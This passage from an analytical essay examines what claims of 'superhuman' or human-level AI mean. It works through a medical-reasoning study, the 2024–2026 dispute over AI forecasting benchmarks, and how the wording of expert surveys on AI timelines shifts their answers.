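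*Science* published the study in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. The word "superhuman" no longer appeared in the title, abstract or text. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) now wrote that the model "outperformed physician baselines" in all experiments.

| Cases | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 143 published diagnostic puzzles | Doctors from an earlier study, on 101 of the cases | Model more accurate |
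| 20 teaching cases | Senior and trainee doctors from an earlier study | Model's reasoning earned full marks on 78 of 80 answers, against 28 of 80 for senior doctors and 16 of 72 for trainees |
| 5 cases about treatment decisions | Doctors from an earlier study | Median of 89% for the model, 34% for doctors without AI and 41% for doctors with GPT-4, an older model |
| 6 diagnostic cases | 50 general physicians from an earlier study | Median of 97% for the model and 74% for doctors without AI |
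| 5 cases about estimating probabilities | 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Model similar to GPT-4; clinicians' estimates varied more |
| 76 emergency-room patients | 2 senior internal medicine doctors | At first assessment, model right or very close for 67%, doctors for 55% and 50% |

The study's "hundreds of physicians" come almost entirely from earlier studies of the written cases. The emergency-room test, the most realistic one, compared the model with only two physicians, neither of them an emergency specialist. The test was otherwise careful, in that two other doctors scored the answers without knowing which came from the model, and could rarely tell. But the model's lead over the better of the two physicians shrank from nine patients at first assessment to two by hospital admission.

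"Outperformed" is also too strong for some of the results. On the six diagnostic cases, the estimated lead over doctors without AI was 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 41. On the teaching cases, the model was not significantly better at listing the dangerous conditions a doctor must not miss, which might matter more to a patient than full marks for reasoning.

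The 55-point lead on treatment decisions is the most striking number, and probably the hardest to interpret. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science*, allenlimd argues that the lead doesn't clearly show that the model is better than doctors. A marking scheme that awards points for each suitable step can favour whoever writes the longest list, and a busy doctor may write down only the steps that matter most. Gustavo Carneiro, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, praised the study but pointed out that the emergency-room task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients.

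Dropping "superhuman" fixed none of these weaknesses, but it stopped readers from assuming that the model had beaten the best doctors, or doctors at their whole job. Brodeur and colleagues used only text in their tests, while doctors also examine patients and notice how distressed they are. The results support the narrower claim that o1's written diagnoses were better than those of these two internists when little information was available.

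### Uneven abilities and single scores

A model can do better than doctors on some parts of a medical exam and worse on others. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested recent models on prenatal diagnosis. Two got every matching question right, and overall the models did about as well as a mid-career physician or better. On questions that required combining a patient's history with test results, even the best model scored up to 25 points lower than the chief physician.

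An exam's overall score depends on its mix of questions. Suppose an AI scores 100% on recall questions and 60% on case questions, while a doctor scores 85% on both. If half the questions test recall, the doctor scores higher, by 85% to 80%. If three-quarters do, the AI scores higher, by 90% to 85%. A precise threshold for superhuman performance on the whole exam would therefore depend on the mix the examiner chose.

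Even when researchers report tasks separately, they still need to test people on each one. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 standard cases. The models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and did better at the final diagnosis. This shows that the models perform unevenly across tasks, but it doesn't show where they are worse than doctors, who may also find differential diagnosis harder.

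A precise threshold works best for a narrow task with a clear score, a named group of people and fixed conditions. For example, someone could test whether a system "beats the top-ranked professional in at least 90% of ordinary games, with no head start". They could also test whether it "lists the right diagnosis more often than a random sample of emergency doctors, given the same records", though that would require many doctors.

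It is much harder to confirm that an AI is superhuman whatever its opponents do. No number of wins in ordinary games can prove this, because one good attack could still refute it. The repaired KataGo had won 1,000 games in a row against one attacker before another beat it 1,048 times out of 1,048. A tester can still set a limited standard, such as surviving a month of attacks from a team with a stated budget, but meeting it does not guarantee that the AI would withstand better attackers.

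To set a precise threshold for "superhuman doctor", someone has to list the parts of the job, then either decide how much each one counts or set a separate pass mark for each and require the AI to pass them all. This is feasible for a job with a few dozen important tasks. But the usual definition of superintelligence covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", and nobody has a complete list of those or a human score for each one.

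## The dispute over superhuman forecasting, 2024 to 2026

Since September 2024, researchers, companies and professional forecasters have argued about whether AI is superhuman at forecasting, partly because some of the evidence was bad and partly because they compared AI with different groups of people. Forecasting should be one of the easier skills on which to judge whether an AI is superhuman, because it is a single skill with an agreed way of keeping score, and thousands of people practise it in public.

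Most of them use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance:

- If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who knew every answer in advance would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Scores are comparable only when the questions are the same or equally hard, because anyone can score almost 0 on whether the sun will rise, while nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on coin tosses.

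### FiveThirtyNine

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, had recently said that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it had arrived. Their technical report was titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, referring to large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

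The bot was OpenAI's GPT-4o model with instructions to search for news articles, list reasons for and against the event, weigh them, and give a probability. Phan and colleagues tested it on 177 past events from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a crowd forecast. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, give or take 1.4 points, and the crowd's was 87.0%.

That is a tie, and they claimed no more than that. They argued that crowds of experienced forecasters are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches a crowd must be superhuman too. They explicitly defined "superhuman" as "around crowd level in accuracy", and they listed things the bot did badly, such as forecasting events only days away.

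Readers had to guess what "accuracy" meant. One suggested that it was the average probability given to whatever happened, a measure that rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.58 by forecasting 70% and 0.70 by forecasting 100%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the 70% forecast does better, with an expected score of 0.21 compared with 0.30.

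The bot did slightly worse than the crowd on the Brier score, where lower is better. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, the bot scored 0.0999 and the crowd 0.0952. The bot moved ahead, with 0.0934, only after Phan and colleagues applied a statistical correction for over- or underconfidence to its forecasts but not to the crowd's.

### The reply from FutureSearch

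FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, answered with a critique of four papers, including the one by Phan and colleagues. The company began by declaring a conflict of interest, since much of its work would be obsolete if a simple program built around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level. Readers could allow for this conflict because the main criticisms relied on figures from the papers themselves.

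FutureSearch defined a superhuman forecaster as one that consistently beats the crowd on a large enough number of randomly chosen questions from a high-quality forecasting site. Under this definition, an AI that only matches the crowd is human-level. FutureSearch acknowledged that someone could demand more, such as beating every person and every combination of people, but thought this too hard to measure.

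Under these definitions, the result that Phan and colleagues called superhuman would be human-level even if every number in their report were correct, so that part of the disagreement is only about what "superhuman" means.

The rest of the dispute was about evidence. Phan and colleagues had tested the bot on events that were already over, a method called backtesting, and had tried to hide the outcomes from it. FutureSearch warned that it is extremely hard to keep out information about the outcomes. Commenters had already found an example in the comments on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong version of the announcement. One of the bot's test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A commenter searched Google for such an attack, with a cutoff of October 2023, and the first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The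 commenter later found that the bot's code checked when articles had last changed, but doubted that the check was reliable.

GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the answers. Phan and colleagues assumed that the data ended in October 2023. Danny Halawi, lead author of another of the four papers, noticed that the model could name the person who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, which was the subject of a Metaculus question. Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. One commenter observed that the bot was about as far behind the crowd as it was ahead of someone who always says 50%. Another commenter wanted someone else to repeat the test before trusting it, which seems fair, since Halawi had published it only as a thread on social media.

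Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, later found subtler leaks. If a question written in 2021 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, a forecaster who knows that it was settled by 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues estimated that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's paper had a similar flaw. Search engine rankings can also reveal later events. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date only became politically famous in 2021.

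### Two margins

FutureSearch thought *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi and colleagues, was by far the best of the four papers, but objected to its summary. The abstract says the system "nears the crowd aggregate", but the system's Brier score was .179 and the crowd's was .149. The difference is .03, and elsewhere in the paper Halawi and colleagues treat anything above .02 as a large margin. FutureSearch suggested they could equally have reported a large remaining gap between AI and human-level forecasting. "Approaching" is compatible with both descriptions, so the fault is one of emphasis and can't mislead a reader who knows the two scores.

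*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Schoenegger and colleagues, had a more serious problem. They combined forecasts from 12 language models, nine of which had no internet access, and reported that this "LLM crowd" was not statistically different from a human crowd. But they used only 31 questions, so they could have missed even a fairly large difference. They also treated two groups as equivalent if their Brier scores were within .081 of each other.

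This standard is too lenient under any definition of "human-level." The human crowd scored .19 and always answering 50% scores .25, a difference of .06, so by this standard a person who answered 50% to every question would match the crowd. The standard would also make superforecasters equivalent to ordinary participants in the same tournament. FutureSearch gave their average scores as .146 and .195, a difference of only .049.

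### Is the crowd already superhuman?

A commenter called kqr accepted FutureSearch's criticisms of method but questioned its definition of "superhuman". kqr argued that if the crowd already performs at a superhuman level, it is unfair to make an AI beat the crowd before calling it superhuman. Phan and colleagues had used the same premise.

There is a mathematical reason to think that crowds are better than people. If a crowd forecast is the simple average of its members' forecasts, then

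$$\text{members' average Brier score} = \text{crowd's Brier score} + \text{variance of the forecasts}$$

If one person forecasts 60% and another 100%, the crowd forecast is their average, 80%. If the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.08, while the crowd scores 0.04. If it doesn't happen, their average is 0.68 and the crowd's score is 0.64. Either way, the crowd's score is 0.04 better than its members' average. But the crowd doesn't necessarily beat its best member, who scores a perfect 0 in the first case.

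FutureSearch replied that a few particularly enthusiastic and smart people perform at roughly the level of the Metaculus crowd, so the bar shouldn't be much lower. It added that the papers themselves used this comparison. The second point is a good answer to Schoenegger and colleagues, who claimed to rival the crowd without showing it, but it doesn't address kqr's question about what the word should mean. The first point is more useful because it implies that the crowd is better than nearly everyone but not everyone, so whether it is superhuman depends on which people it is compared with.

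Another commenter suggested that the Metaculus crowd does well partly because it gives more weight to recent predictions. If so, an AI that reads the latest news could beat most individuals without having better judgement.

The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Phan and colleagues said their bot was better than experienced human forecasters, and FutureSearch was fairly confident that some AI systems of the time could be better than such forecasters. But FutureSearch thought it very unlikely that any system was close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus users.

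### ForecastBench

The surest way to prevent leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that does this, with a constant supply of new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, now asks 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and inflation rates. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

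In its early results, superforecasters came first and the median forecast of the general public came second, ahead of every AI. By October 2025 the public had dropped to 22nd. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model (lower is better). Schoenegger and colleagues' margin was also 0.081, by coincidence. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range of December 2025 to January 2028.

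The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed, and the model answered none of the same questions. Bastani and colleagues therefore adjusted these Brier scores for the difficulty of each question. For market questions, they measured difficulty by how wrong the market was. If the market gave an event a 70% chance and it happened, the market's Brier score was 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scored 0.04, which is 0.05 better than the market. This is a sensible way to compare people and models that answered different questions, but it isn't as good as giving them the same ones.

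A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought the comparison was unfair to AI. It compared a single model with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. The commenter asked how the best model compared with the best individual, but readers couldn't tell from the published scores.

### Parity in July 2026

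The argument restarted in early July 2026, when Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The post was more cautious than its title and described the best people and the best bots as too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans in everything else. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans had taken the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen had come third.

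Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, gathers recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median, which no AI had done before.

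The Institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that the statistical bridge from then to now becomes less reliable with time. The results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none, as Schoenegger and colleagues' paper had already illustrated. The Institute's evidence is much stronger than theirs because it comes from far more questions, but it supports no more than "likely parity".

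Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, replied within days with *Not So Fast*, which complained that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts they are compared with date from July 2024. It also objected that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although discussion and updating are essential to how the company's forecasters work. It cited a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

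One critic thought ForecastBench was unfair to AI because it used a group's median, and another thought it was unfair to people because the group hadn't worked as a team. Both are right that a different comparison class could change the result. A median of people working separately is stronger than a typical superforecaster and probably weaker than an organised team. The complaint about the frozen baseline is instead about missing evidence. Superforecasters in 2026 have better AI tools than they had in 2024 and might score better, but nobody can tell by how much without collecting new forecasts from them.

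The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to be public as of early December. Good Judgment expects the round to settle little if it repeats the old design. The company's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* (Hatch) instead proposes a contest in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information.

### What the market questions measure

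Good Judgment also objected to the questions. The Institute values market questions because they often require judgement about unusual events. Two of its examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment called these dataset questions "in market clothing", since sports databases and climate records can help to answer them. The criticism is reasonable for those two examples, but others from the same test are about war casualties and disease outbreaks.

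A bigger problem is that models can copy the market. Forecasters on ForecastBench's main leaderboard can see what the market predicted when the questions were written, ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the market's prediction. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and for 26 of 122 questions it submitted exactly the same number. A model that copies accurate markets will score well without showing any skill of its own.

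Good Judgment asked whether the leading systems of 2026 were doing the same. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested this by comparing each entry with the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, so most would have improved by copying it. Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close to showing that they could beat the market. Cassi's adjusted score was 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better.

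Copying the market price can't by itself explain those two scores, because the adjustment compares each forecast with the market price on the day it was due, so an exact copy of that price would score zero. But the evidence is weak, because about two of the 527 entries would score this well by luck, and the superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 market questions. Dominus still takes the two results seriously because the Institute and Good Judgment had singled out these forecasters before the analysis. Human forecasters had also seen the market price, and one superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

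Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published rating on market questions changed while their forecasts stayed the same. In spring 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on a new scale from 0 to 100. By August their rating had dropped to 75.6, mainly because the scale depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, which had increased. A threshold such as "above 80" would have meant something different in August than in April.

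Good Judgment's evidence that its forecasters are better is also limited. It cites a Financial Times experiment in which an AI only matched the market on American interest-rate decisions and, according to its explanations, relied on market prices. It says superforecasters beat the market in September 2025, when they were 100% sure of a cut and the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but this improved on the market's Brier score by less than 0.01, and they would have lost a full point if they had been wrong.

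### Live contests with professionals

Metaculus runs contests much closer to the one Good Judgment wants. It gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best bots. A score below zero means the bots did worse than the Pros.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
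| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The latest scores are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The bots had almost closed the gap with the Pros, which was still wide in mid-2025. In the individual rankings, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and the best bot beat the other six. This ranking slightly overstates the best bot's skill, because the winner among 274 bots is more likely to owe its place to luck than the winner among ten people.

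Whether AI forecasters match professionals also depends on which bots are competing. The top ten were practically level with the Pros, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 and clearly did not match them.

Some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting and works with Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he thought they were close, mainly because an AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. In November, Alexander (2026) went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He made an exception for conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash,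 where experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters.

### Faulty tests and different meanings

By Phan and colleagues' own figures, FiveThirtyNine is superhuman under their definition and human-level under FutureSearch's, so that disagreement is about the word. But in Halawi's rerun it was far behind the crowd, which makes it neither superhuman nor human-level. The leaks and the one-sided correction therefore mattered more than the choice of word. If the rerun is right, replacing "superhuman" with "as accurate as the Metaculus crowd" would have made the claim clearer, but it would still have been false.

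The word may still have done some harm. The social media thread that announced the bot passed 500,000 views in two days. The thread explained that "superhuman" meant about as good as groups of human forecasters, but the explanation was easily lost, and even FutureSearch left it out when quoting the thread. Saying that the bot matched a crowd of forecasters would have been less exciting, but anyone quoting the claim would have had to include the comparison.

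Definitions matter more now that the scores are close. In 2024 a bot that trailed the crowd by 0.054 was not superhuman by any serious definition. In 2026 the best systems can be ahead of one group of skilled people, level with another and behind a third. Alexander and Hatch disagree even about the word "superforecaster". Alexander uses it for top forecasters in general. Hatch points out that it is Good Judgment's trademark, that Metaculus Pros don't qualify, and that superforecasting is a team process, so an AI could match every Pro and still not be a superforecaster in Hatch's sense.

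How far an AI exceeds the best human forecasters could become the next source of confusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* proposes "ultraforecasting" for AI far beyond the best humans, since "superforecasting" is already in use. Even that advantage might look modest. In the post's most optimistic estimate, when a market of skilled people gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, the AI would on average give it 62%.

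In the table below, "superhuman" means more accurate by any margin. "The public" means the median member of the public in ForecastBench, and "the crowd" means the Metaculus crowd. The 2026 entries for the crowd rely on Alexander's rough estimates, which put the best specialised systems somewhat above the crowd. The last row uses Metaculus Pros in place of superforecasters, because nobody has published a newer test against Good Judgment's own.

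| Date | Superhuman against the public? | Against the crowd? | Against one superforecaster? | Against the superforecaster median? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | No | No; a claimed tie failed in a rerun | Not tested | No |
| October 2025 | Yes | Probably not | Not tested | No, 0.101 to 0.081 |
| July 2026 | Yes | Probably, for the best systems | Too close to call | Not shown; probably level |
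| December 2026 | Yes | Probably, for the best systems | Yes against six of ten Pros, no against four | Not shown; level with the Pro team |

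## How much expert disagreement comes from wording

Part of the argument over FiveThirtyNine was about the word "superhuman", and part was about whether the bot could forecast as well as the crowd. The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a general way to separate the two. He calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means.

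### Banning the word

Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so once people say which meaning they have in mind, they have nothing left to argue about.

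People often struggle to say what they mean by a word, so Chalmers recommends a test that doesn't require a definition:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a claim, stated without the word, that the parties still disagree about. Agreeing on this claim should lead reasonable people to agree on the original question.
3. If there is such a claim, the dispute is at least partly about facts. If there isn't, it is almost certainly verbal.

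If people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet stop using the word "planet", they will probably have nothing left to dispute. But people who disagree about whether O.J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife.

Yudkowsky gave similar advice in a 2008 essay, *Taboo Your Words*, named after a party game in which players must describe a word without saying it. Suppose two people are arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there. If they can't say "sound", they have to talk about pressure waves in the air or someone's experience of hearing, and they discover that they agree about both.

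The test can fail for very basic words such as "good", because a language may have no other way to express what is at issue. "Superhuman" doesn't have this problem, since people can easily describe what an AI does and whom it beats. Running the test is still better than guessing the result. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that anyone who dismisses a careful debate as merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof.

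### Does superhuman AI already exist?

Suppose Ann says that superhuman AI already exists, and Ben says that it doesn't. They could apply the test like this:

1. They both give up "superhuman", along with near-synonyms such as "superintelligent" and "smarter than us".
2. Each restates the claim. Ann meant that machines beat every human at chess. Ben meant that no machine beats the best people at almost every kind of mental work.
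3. Each considers the other's claim. If Ben accepts the one about chess and Ann accepts the one about mental work, their dispute was verbal and they can stop.
4. If they still disagree, they look for a claim they could check. Ann might think that today's best model could do a typical software team's work for a month without help, while Ben doubts it.
5. They make sure that this claim matters to the original dispute. If Ben would go on denying that superhuman AI exists even after a successful month, they were arguing about something else and need to keep looking.

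They may have to repeat the process, because the new claim can contain another unclear phrase. For example, "without help" might or might not allow a manager to answer the model's questions.

The result depends on the people as well as the sentence. Ann and Ben might have no factual disagreement, while two researchers who use exactly the same words have a large one. Chalmers also allows for partly verbal disputes, and arguments about superhuman AI are probably often of this kind. Someone who sets a high bar for the word may also have a low opinion of current models, and then both contribute to the disagreement.

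### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has accidentally produced some of the best evidence on how much wording matters. In October 2023 it sent a survey invitation to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts kept the invitation vague about the topic and paid people to respond so that those with strong views would not dominate. Each participant saw randomly chosen versions of the questions.

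*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers to two questions about when machines would outdo people at everything. One question, put to 1,714 respondents, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, put to 774 respondents, asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job without help, better and more cheaply than people. Both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

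Each respondent gave three combinations of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. AI Impacts had asked the same two questions in 2016 and 2022.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
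| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks. A surgeon's tasks, for example, include examining patients, operating, and deciding what to do next. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, and it could be earlier, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. In all three surveys, the date for occupations was more than sixty years later. Because respondents were assigned their questions at random, it is very unlikely that those asked about occupations just happened to be more sceptical about AI.

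Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. Part of it may be a real difference between the questions, since only the task question told people to assume no major disruption to science. But this can't plausibly account for most of the gap. Among respondents asked about fixed dates, the median chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Someone who held both views, and thought a disruption would rule out full automation, would have to put the chance of a major disruption within 20 years at about 93%, because 2% is one-fifteenth of 30%.

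The other explanations concern how people read and answered the questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added that "occupation" may have made people think of physical work, or of employers actually replacing staff, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. If so, the two groups were picturing different events, though the definitions gave them little reason to. The 69-year gap is better evidence that wording affected the answers than that respondents had two distinct ideas about AI in mind.

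Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the individual answers. Among people who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, 3.5 times as long. Among those asked about tasks, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 years to 50, a factor of about seven. By this rough measure, the wording had a large effect, but the differences between experts who read the same question were larger. Some of those differences may also come from wording, since two people can read "every task" differently.

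Respondents didn't seem to notice how much their answers differed. Of the 671 who were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date for tasks, 44% answered "Not much" and only 10% "A lot".

Most readers see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the survey and found that seven gave either date, six of them only the earlier one, for tasks. To discourage selective quotation, Adamczewski pools the two sets of answers and, with a different method of averaging, gets a single date of 2073. But pooling hides the gap between the two sets of answers, which is the best reason not to rely on that date. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion on this question "undefined or unstable".

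### When the definition stays the same

The way a question is asked can change forecasts even when the definition is clear. Half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave the year by which success would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of success by a given year. For the task milestone, the first format produced a 50% chance within 17 years and the second within 34. Both groups had the same definition of "every task", so a better definition would not remove this gap.

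Estimates of risk can be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of the odds of unlikely events. Comparing AI risk figures from two surveys is therefore unsafe unless the questions match closely, even when both surveys define the risk the same way.

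The same abbreviation can also stand for different milestones. In the AI Impacts surveys, HLMI means "high-level machine intelligence", which covers every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence", reached when machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A chart of "expert forecasts of HLMI" could easily mix forecasts of the two milestones.

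### The June 2026 panel

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but was still preparing the results for publication in October 2025. A newer set of forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June and based on a survey in April and May. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

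- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These are forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and they are conditional on that agreement happening before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Without the condition, the experts' date is the year their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. The median conditional forecasts are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that year is about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians as if they belonged to one person.

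The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the AI Impacts date for every task, but the two groups were predicting different things. Under the Institute's milestone, the AI doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job, and can cost up to five times as much as a person. In those respects the milestone is much easier to reach, so a forecaster who expects it in 2047 is probably less optimistic about AI than one who expects the AI Impacts milestone that year. Chalmers calls it verbal agreement when a difference in meaning hides a disagreement about the facts, and people who look only for verbal disputes will miss it.

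A footnote to the Institute's post describes the milestone as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best human can perform far better than someone at the 90th percentile, and the post doesn't show whether every forecaster had the 90th percentile in mind.

An earlier round of the same panel led to a more serious mix-up. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. But the survey had asked what share of the panel would later choose this scenario as the best description of events. Someone certain that progress would be slower would still have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The Institute reworded its summary after critics pointed out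 the problem, which titotal describes in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The 2026 question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, but its date is still a forecast of when people will recognise AGI, which could be later than when AGI exists.

### Has AGI arrived?

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by four academics at the University of California, San Diego, from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does. According to Subasioglu and Subasioglu, the four academics judge language models by a series of increasingly demanding levels of performance. They admit that nobody can explain in detail how the models acquired their abilities, but hold that performance should settle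 the question.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that the claim depends on redefining AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high test scores are poor evidence of such competence.

Chalmers has a variant of the test for disputes like this, the "subscript gambit", which gives each side's meaning of the contested word its own label. Let AGI₁ be a system that performs as well as people across the levels in the *Nature* comment. Let AGI₂ be a system that is reliable in new situations, pursues lasting goals, and doesn't depend on people to set up and check its work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that models do well on many tests, so they could grant that AGI₁ exists, or nearly does, while denying that AGI₂ does. If Chen and colleagues also think AGI₂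 doesn't exist yet, the two sides mostly disagree about which of these should be called AGI.

The history of the term can't settle much, because even if Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right about what AGI used to mean, that wouldn't show whether any model can run a laboratory. Their history is also awkward for their argument. They object to judging intelligence by behaviour without looking at the mechanism, but they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as part of the original standard, and its formula counts the rewards an agent earns, however it earns them.

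Quattrociocchi and colleagues' emphasis on mechanism is harder to classify as a verbal or substantive disagreement. In one study they describe, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers. Someone who cares only about the ratings can accept these findings and still call the models intelligent, so that part of the disagreement is about wording. But if an unfamiliar method also makes a model fail in unfamiliar cases, the mechanism matters to everyone, whatever they mean by intelligence.

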